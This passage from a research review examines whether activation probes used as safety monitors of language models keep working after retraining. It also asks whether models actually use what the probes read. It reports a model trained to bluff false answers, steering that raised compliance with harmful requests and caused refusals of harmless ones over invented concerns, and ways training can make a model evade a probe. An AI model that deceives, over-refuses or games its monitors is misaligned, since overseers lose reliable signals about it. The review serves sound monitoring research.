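| New behaviour, same activations | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

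A change in behaviour matters more for a propensity probe than for a concept probe, because it changes V(x) but not the concept label. In the last row, a probe calibrated before training would predict an average rate of 60% for harmful requests, 12 times the true rate. The probe could also rank prompts incorrectly if training mainly stopped the model from answering the requests it used to answer most often. Refitting the probe with the old labels would repeat these errors, because those labels describe the old model's responses, so correcting the probe requires new samples from the updated model.

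### Rotation with little loss of accuracy

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measures the effect of rotation in four model families. It trains a probe on each base model with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, that contain similarly alarming words. It then applies the probe unchanged to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model, and to the chat model that the base model's developer released. The probe is always tested on a type of prompt left out of its training.

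| Base model | AUROC, base | Rotation, distilled | AUROC, distilled | Rotation, chat | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. AUROC never fell by more than 0.011, and it rose in five of the eight cases. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

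In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the cosine rule. This may be because real activations have thousands of coordinates, and part of the rotation lies in directions that do not affect the probe's score. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

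Thresholds transferred much less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the base models, where only the dataset had changed. Distillation also increased false alarms. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

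The labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, and the study did not measure how any of the models responded. It therefore shows that a probe for harmful prompts can keep working after further training, but not whether a probe for a model's propensity to produce unsafe outputs would. It also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning checkpoints in a preliminary run had barely changed from their base models.

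### When retraining damages a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found larger drops in probe performance after much lighter training. Duan trained probes for four targets on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 2% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with adapters did so in 43% of tests, and training adapters on top of a quantised model did so in 54%.

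Updates degraded probes for some targets more often than for others. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a target that Duan calls refusal-compliance. That last target uses XSTest's "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which do not depend on what the model does, so its stability is not evidence that a probe for actual refusals would still work after an update.

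The harm probes may have done worse here than in the four-family study because the two studies took activations from different layers and tokens. Duan tested six preset layers and used only the last token of the prompt. The four-family study used its training data to choose the best layer and averaged the last eight tokens.

In most cases, the updated model's activations still contained the information the probe needed. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the unchanged probe. This repair worked in all 111 cases that needed one, meaning that the probe regained at least half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70.

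This repair could make a propensity probe's predictions worse. A perfect map would remove any sign of the new behaviour from the activations, so the probe would give every prompt the same score as it did on the old model and predict the old model's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can rotate directions as well. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in the trained model had an average cosine of 0.45 with its counterpart in the original, an angle of about 63°. A refitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.00, but the task was easy, since word counts alone reached 0.991. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training would preserve a subtler distinction.

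A harder task gave a less reassuring result. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. Their probe decodes the correct task from the activation at the end of the prompt. During reinforcement learning on code, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted to the base model, and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint.

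Refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between the two probes does not distinguish rotation from lost information. The figures are also accuracies, and a shift in scores can lower accuracy even if the direction stays the same. The refitted probe's decline might mean that the model had lost some of the information, or that a linear probe could no longer recover it.

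*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks for such cases. A researcher reuses the old probe, then refits a linear probe at the same layer, then tries a nonlinear probe, then other layers, and finally has a different model read the text. If the old probe fails but a refitted linear probe works, the model still represents the concept in a form that a linear probe can read. If every check inside the model fails, the model may no longer represent the concept.

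### A readable concept and a new behaviour

None of these checks would reveal a change in how the model acts on the information. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced a clear example of such a change using logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model earned a reward for answering "underivable" only if a program accepted its list of everything that does follow, but it earned a fixed reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof.

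Before reinforcement learning, the program accepted 77% of the lists written by Bottman and Oblomkov's main model, which has 3 billion parameters. If both rewards are 1, an honest attempt at an underivable problem earns 0.77 on average, while a false "derivable", which they call a bluff, always earns 1. In ten runs that started from this model, the model ended up giving the true verdict on at most 20% of underivable problems.

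They fitted a linear probe for derivability before this training and kept it fixed. On the ten bluffing models, it still separated derivable from underivable problems with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. The scores of underivable problems had moved towards those of derivable ones, but mostly remained below them. In runs that ended with an honest model, the same probe at the same threshold was right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

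Correcting the threshold would help a team identify which problems are derivable, but it would make the probe worse at predicting the model's answers. The model called most underivable problems derivable, and the old threshold classified them the same way. With a corrected threshold, the probe would predict true answers that the model rarely gave. Moving the threshold would not change the AUROC for derivability.

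The evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task. But a program can determine the correct answer to every problem, so it is clear that the model's answers became false while the correct answers stayed decodable.

Ordinary post-training can also change how a model's answers depend on what it represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Linear probes distinguished well between German texts written by people and by AI, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Probes on that task performed at or near their maximum in every model, although several base models answered poorly until they were post-trained.

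In another experiment, Laubrock added only 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Probes on the activations of the texts themselves changed little, so a probe at those positions would have shown almost no sign of either change.

When Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model, those at positions after the text carried the change in behaviour from the middle layers onwards, while those at the text itself did not. A propensity probe at the end of the prompt may therefore be more likely to detect new behaviour than one that averages over the user's words.

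Further training can also strengthen the link between the information a probe reads and the model's output. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-2-7B through fine-tuning on example dialogues, and its errors on their task fell from 194 to 58 in 400 prompts. Although the probe was trained to identify the correct answer rather than to predict the model's output, the rank correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the possible answers rose from 0.37 to 0.67.

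### Probes used during reinforcement learning

Some developers use probes during reinforcement learning to lower the reward for unwanted behaviour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that optimising a model against a fixed probe can make the probe uninformative, even if it was accurate before training.

Training can also change the length of responses, which causes the same problem for a probe applied to responses that long prompts caused for the Gemini probes. Suppose that 50 tokens of a response show the unwanted behaviour and score 1, while all others score 0. The average score is 0.25 for a 200-token response but only 0.05 for a 1,000-token one. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on longer responses. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 1,000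 chance of exceeding the threshold, the false alarm rate is 18% for harmless responses of 200 tokens and 63% for those of 1,000.

Attention pooling reduces the dilution. The probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

score = Σ a_t (w·h_t) + b, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s).

If the 50 relevant tokens each count 55 times as much as the others, the average in the example becomes 0.95 for the short response and 0.74 for the long one, so length still has an effect, but a much smaller one. Wong and colleagues use a probe of this general kind, based on Kramár and colleagues' design for Gemini. They set its threshold to give 5% false positives on validation data, but that rate may no longer hold if training changes the length or style of the responses.

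Comparing responses of similar length is a simple way to check whether probe scores fell only because responses got shorter. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to discourage a model from continuing to reason after it could already give the correct answer. Training shortened responses to school mathematics problems by 19%, which could by itself have lowered the scores. On programming problems, they sorted responses into five groups by length, and in every group the probe flagged fewer responses than with ordinary training.

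Parekh and Goyal also applied the probe to a frozen copy of the original model rather than to the model being trained. The copy processes each response the model in training generates, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Since neither the copy nor the probe changes, the same text always gets the same score, regardless of rotation or shifts inside the trained model. On programming problems with fresh labels, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after the model's training. It had been 0.928 on held-out data when they first trained the probe, so the later examples may have been easier to tell apart.

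Scoring each response with a frozen copy of the model requires one extra pass. In Parekh and Goyal's setup, this pass took about 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for a training update on a similar response.

Even when a probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the text it scores can drift as the model is trained. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write problems that another model, the solver, would solve in one to three of eight attempts. A probe on a frozen copy of the problem-writing model supplied the reward, which avoided running the solver during training. For one solver, the share of coding problems in the desired range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by the solver's actual attempts, but the problems narrowed to a small range of topics. Using the lowest score from several probes as the reward reduced this narrowing and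 kept most of the gain.

The original probe can also lose accuracy on the trained model's activations when a separate model does the scoring during training. Fel and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B agent to write arithmetic expressions that equal a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the number and told the agent not to open a file that held it. In one version, a separate frozen model scored the agent's text. The agent came to open the file only rarely, but a probe from the start of training became less accurate at recognising forbidden actions from the agent's activations. Its accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, while a refitted probe reached at least 0.97.

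A probe on a frozen copy of the model can't track how further training changes propensity before a response. The copy's activations at the end of a given prompt stay the same, so the probe keeps returning its original estimate of V(x). To follow the new model, the probe must read that model's activations and learn from its recent responses, which is why POISE refits its probes throughout training.

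## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can predict a model's behaviour from information that has no influence on that behaviour. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information if changing it would change the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network, small enough to work through by hand, in which some information is decodable but not used.

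The network adds three digits, i, j and k. It has three hidden units, and its output is a weighted sum of their values. For the input (1, 2, 3), they are:

| Hidden unit | Value | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| i + j | 3 | 0 |
| i + j + k | 6 | 1 |
| k | 3 | 0 |

A probe on the i + j unit recovers i + j perfectly, since that is the unit's value. But the unit's output weight is zero, so setting the unit to 0 or 1,000 leaves the output at 6.

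The unit even predicts the output fairly well. If the digits are random and independent, i + j has a correlation of √(2/3), or about 0.82, with the total. Someone who measured only correlations could easily mistake the unit for a step in the calculation.

Language models encode properties that they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy therefore question, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), whether a probe's accuracy shows that a property matters to the model. Geiger and colleagues trained a version of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could decode the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few of those locations influenced the answer in the expected way. Correcting the probes' scores with control tasks made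 no qualitative difference.

### Removing what the probe reads

The most direct test of use is to delete the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's direction, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

After this edit, w·h̃ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every prompt the same score. The model then continues its computation from h̃.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information such as part of speech from BERT's representations to test whether the model needs it to predict words. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

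A single edit often leaves the information in place. In the adding network, for example, a new probe could still recover i + j exactly after the i + j unit was deleted, because i + j equals the total minus k. Amnesic probing therefore fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case where removing one direction changed the model's behaviour but did not erase the target information.

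Removing a direction can change behaviour by damaging the model in general. *Refit the Probe* checks for this by also removing each of 200 random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Removing the probe's direction had a larger effect than removing any of the others. The test can also go wrong by removing the wrong direction. This happens, for example, when a probe is fitted to standardised activations and its weights are not each divided by the standard deviation of their coordinate.

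Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same output by another route. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two activation values is high, and both are high for harmful requests. Deleting one value would not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, even though it uses both.

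*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that removing a linear probe's direction from the activations of the language model Minerva-7B did not correct the model's falsehoods. The probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. The study removed its direction at every position in a band of layers, for 25 prompts on which the model had produced a falsehood in place of the true word. The true word returned in none of them, and the output changed in only 3, no more than when the study removed an unrelated control direction. Removing the direction for the false word restored the true one in 11 cases, so this kind of edit could correct some of the falsehoods, but the probe's direction was not sustaining them. The model might still have used another copy of the same information.

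### Swapping and adding activations

Activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, copies activations from one run of the model into another. If the adding network computed its total from the i + j unit, then copying that unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. But the output stays at 6. The copied values come from a real input, whereas removal can produce activations that the model would never compute.

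A researcher can copy a whole activation vector from one run into another, or only the part along the probe's direction. Copying the whole vector tests whether anything at that layer and token affects the output, so the researcher has to copy only the part along the probe's direction to test the information the probe reads.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations, scaled by a number α:

h̃ = h + αv.

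If the output changes in the expected way, the direction can influence behaviour. It doesn't follow that the model normally relies on it. One reason is that a probe's direction usually mixes several components. In the adding network, a ridge probe with a very small penalty, fitted to all three units together, would decode i + j perfectly with these weights:

- 2/3 on the i + j unit
- 1/3 on the total
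- −1/3 on k

Adding three times this direction to the activations raises the output by 1. The whole effect comes through the total, and the unit with the largest weight contributes nothing.

The size of the intervention also matters. Suppose ordinary prompts give values between 0 and 3 along some direction, and a later layer responds only to values above 10. Adding 10 would greatly change the model's behaviour, even though the differences between ordinary prompts along that direction would have no effect. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

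Failed steering is ambiguous too, because the attempt may have used the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this on prompts with one-token answers, such as naming the country that Paris is the capital of. Billa applied the model's own final step for turning activations into token probabilities to each layer's activations, and recorded how often the correct answer was the most probable token. Across 24 controlled sets of prompts, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

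This accuracy was zero at a middle layer for the five sets of prompts that Billa examined layer by layer in Gemma-2-2B. A small neural network could still recover more than 70% of the answers from the same activations. Steering had no effect there but worked at late layers. A concept can therefore be present in a form that a simple steering vector doesn't affect, and the model may still convert it into an answer in later layers.

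### Right answers that the model does not give

Information can reach a model's last layer and still have little effect on its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with long filler text after each, and asked for the value of the first name. Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer's activations identified the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

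Karim and colleagues express the gap with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the correct value, H the activations and Y the model's answer, they define

available information = I(V; H), and

used information = I(V; Y).

Identifying one of 50 equally likely values takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. By a standard bound, a probe accuracy of 0.739 shows that the activations hold at least 3.3 of those bits. An answer that is always wrong may hold as little as 0.03 bits, because it may only rule out one of the 50 values.

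"Used information" in this sense is still a statistical relation between the correct value and the output. The adding network's output therefore contains a lot of used information about i + j, even though the i + j unit has no effect on that output. The definition is less likely to mislead in this experiment because everything that influences the model's answer has to pass through the last-layer activation, where Karim and colleagues placed the probe.

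With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly. It answered 399 correctly when the prompt restated the assignment near the question, so the model could use the information in that easier setting. The tasks are artificial, and Karim and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains failures on ordinary long documents.

A probe for the correct value would predict the model's output very poorly on the trials with wrong answers. The derivability probe in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing study had the same weakness once its threshold was corrected. A propensity probe avoids this problem if its labels come from the model's own responses, because training then favors whatever predicts those responses. But it can still learn a feature that correlates with the responses and that the model doesn't use.

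### Which parts of a probe affect the output

Some components of a probe's direction may affect the model's output while others do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds for a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. The model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

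They split the activations into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how much a tiny change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give less than one. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

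Tiwari and colleagues then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Deleted features | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number deleted |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 0.24 in relative terms, about five times the 0.05 change from deleting the shared features. The features that most influenced the probe therefore had less influence on the model.

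The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. Deleting shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

The 12% overlap is an imperfect measure of how much the model uses what the probe reads, because both rankings have flaws. Sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't reliably show which features the model uses, and deleting the top 16 features in that ranking flipped only 5.4% of answers. The ranking by probe weights can include features that have large weights but are hardly ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's entire direction. This probe does read something that the model uses, but the probe's weights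 alone are not enough to identify it.

The shared features the model uses here push it towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true, so they also don't represent honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Equally accurate probes can rely on different features, as in the adding network. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic probes on this task with several penalty strengths, and all of them reached at least 98% training accuracy. Yet the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features with the probe trained without a penalty. A test of whether the model uses what a probe reads therefore applies only to that fitted probe, and anyone who refits it with another penalty would have to repeat the test.

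The method failed on the probe closest to a safety application, a Qwen3-8B probe that separated correct programs from ones with hard-coded answers to the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's margin between the two, so most of what the probe read lay outside the features available for deletion. Deleting 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the autoencoder's reconstructions but only 2.1% on the real activations.

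### A direction that predicts and changes preferences

Gilg and colleagues make the most thorough case that a model uses the direction a probe finds. Their ridge probes predict a task's utility, the number that best explains the model's choices between pairs of tasks. They fitted the probe for Gemma-3-27B on 4,000 tasks, chose the ridge penalty using another 1,000, and tested on 1,000 more. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with measured utilities. When they left each of 14 topics out of training in turn, the correlation was still 0.834, so the probe captures more than the model's preferences among the training topics.

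As a text baseline, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate text-embedding model with 8 billion parameters. The probe on Gemma's own activations was more accurate, and the difference was larger on topics left out of training.

They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the task fixed. Adding a sentence like "you adore cheese" changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a subtler test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt. When that sentence expressed an interest in a subject, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons with a version that expressed dislike.

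A prompt that gave the model an evil persona even reversed the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and benign tasks. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics, supplied a response that carried out each task, and read the probe at the end of the response. Normally, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. With the text baseline, harmful tasks still scored lower under the persona, though the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

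The sign change appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied response. At the end of the user's prompt, the gap narrowed without reversing, and the text baseline separated harmful from benign tasks better than the preference probe did. A forecast made before the model responds would have to use the end of the prompt, but the best evidence that the probe tracks preferences comes from the end of the response.

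To test whether the probe's direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks, added the direction to the activations of one task's tokens, and subtracted it from the other's. The model chose the first task about 1% of the time under the strongest negative steering and 99% under the strongest positive steering. At both extremes, the added vector was 6% of the average length of an activation vector, and random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, partly because stronger steering made the text less coherent. The exact percentages at the extremes are therefore exploratory, though an effect this large is unlikely to depend on where they set the limit.

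The same direction affected how often the model gave unsafe responses. In a test on 20 prompts ranging from benign to harmful, adding the direction at every token raised compliance with the harmful ones from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns.

### What the preference vector leaves open

When Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from every token, 98% to 99% of the model's choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Deleting random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same. The researchers suggest that the model computes its choice from many directions, so removing this one makes little difference. Deleting one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter, although that would not explain why random deletions had a larger effect. In either case, the direction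 can control the model's choices without being necessary for them.

The probe was most accurate at layer 32, while steering worked from about layer 17 to layer 26 and peaked at layer 23. Patching helps explain this gap. Gilg and colleagues swapped the order of the two tasks, copied the activation at the end of the prompt from one version into the other, and checked whether the model's choice changed to match. Copying the activation at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 on. The choice seems to form at the task's tokens, move to the end of the prompt, and affect the answer from there.

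A probe at the end of the prompt could still decode preferences well beyond layer 35, even though changing the activation there no longer affected the model's behaviour. Information can thus remain readable for many layers after the model has finished using it. This doesn't make a forecast less accurate, but trying to change the model's behaviour at those layers would fail.

In the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was accurate but steering with it had little effect. At the layer that steered best, the probe's correlation was 0.946, but steering in opposite directions changed the steered task's share of choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strongly did not help much. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering at a single layer less effective. So far, the evidence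 that the direction controls choice comes only from Gemma.

The probe transferred to other personas, but only to a limited extent. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the ordinary assistant's. A probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243, so it captured more than the assistant's preferences. But that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variance, far too little for a useful estimate.

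The effect of steering also depended on the persona. Steering by the same positive amount raised compliance with harmful requests to 95% under the evil persona and to 45% without it. The same change along the direction can therefore change propensity by different amounts, even in a single model with fixed weights.

### Whether a predictor needs to be used

For many purposes, a probe can be useful even if the direction it reads doesn't influence the model. Barez and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, arguing that a safety filter has to flag danger and can do so without identifying the mechanism behind it. A text classifier can predict a model's responses without access to its activations.

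The argument works as long as the relation between the correlate and the behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone uses the i + j unit to predict the adding network's output, and the inputs then change so that j is always 0 and k = 9 − 2i, with i between 0 and 4. The unit's value is now i and the output is 9 − i, so their correlation drops from 0.82 to −1, even though the network hasn't changed. A predictor based on the total unit would still be right on every input, because the network computes its output from that unit.

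Reading a direction that the model uses therefore helps a probe most when the prompts change and the model does not. Attackers can change how a request looks, and a correlate such as its topic or phrasing may then stop predicting the response. If the model's response depends on the direction the probe reads, an attack that works through that direction will also change the probe's score.

However, an attack may work through something else, so the type of evidence matters. Steering shows that a high score can produce the behaviour. But a monitor works only if the behaviour won't occur without a high score, and removing the direction is the more relevant test of that. Gemma made nearly all the same choices with the preference direction deleted, so its choices can persist while the probe's score carries no information. The steering result doesn't rule this out in ordinary use.

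The model's use of what the probe reads offers less protection against failed predictions when the model is trained further. Training could reduce the total unit's output weight to zero as easily as it could change any other weight, and a probe that had predicted perfectly would then fail. A probe whose direction passed every test on the old model would need to be tested again on the new one.

Training that penalises the probe's score is a harder case. If the probe reads the i + j unit, training can shrink that unit's input weights to zero, which eliminates the score without changing any output. If the probe reads the total, lowering the score would normally lower the output too, but training could instead halve the unit's input weights and double its output weight, which halves the score and leaves the output unchanged. Evasion is therefore harder, but still possible, when the model uses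 what the probe reads. The loss of information that Wong and colleagues observed when they optimised a model against a fixed probe could happen even in that case.

None of these experiments tests a probe fitted to measured rates of unsafe responses. For a linear probe that predicts such a rate, there is a simple quantitative test. Adding

(δ / ‖w‖²) w

to the activation raises the predicted rate by exactly δ. A researcher could raise the prediction for a set of prompts from 0.1 to 0.3, sample a hundred responses to each prompt, and check whether the measured rate also rises to about 0.3. The push should stay within the range of scores that real prompts produce.

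In the adding network, the ridge probe on all three units would only partly pass the test. Raising its estimate of i + j by 1 raises the output by 0.5, whereas a real increase of 1 in i + j raises it by 1. A similar shortfall in a language model would suggest that part of the probe's prediction comes from correlates. That part is the most likely to fail on new kinds of prompts.
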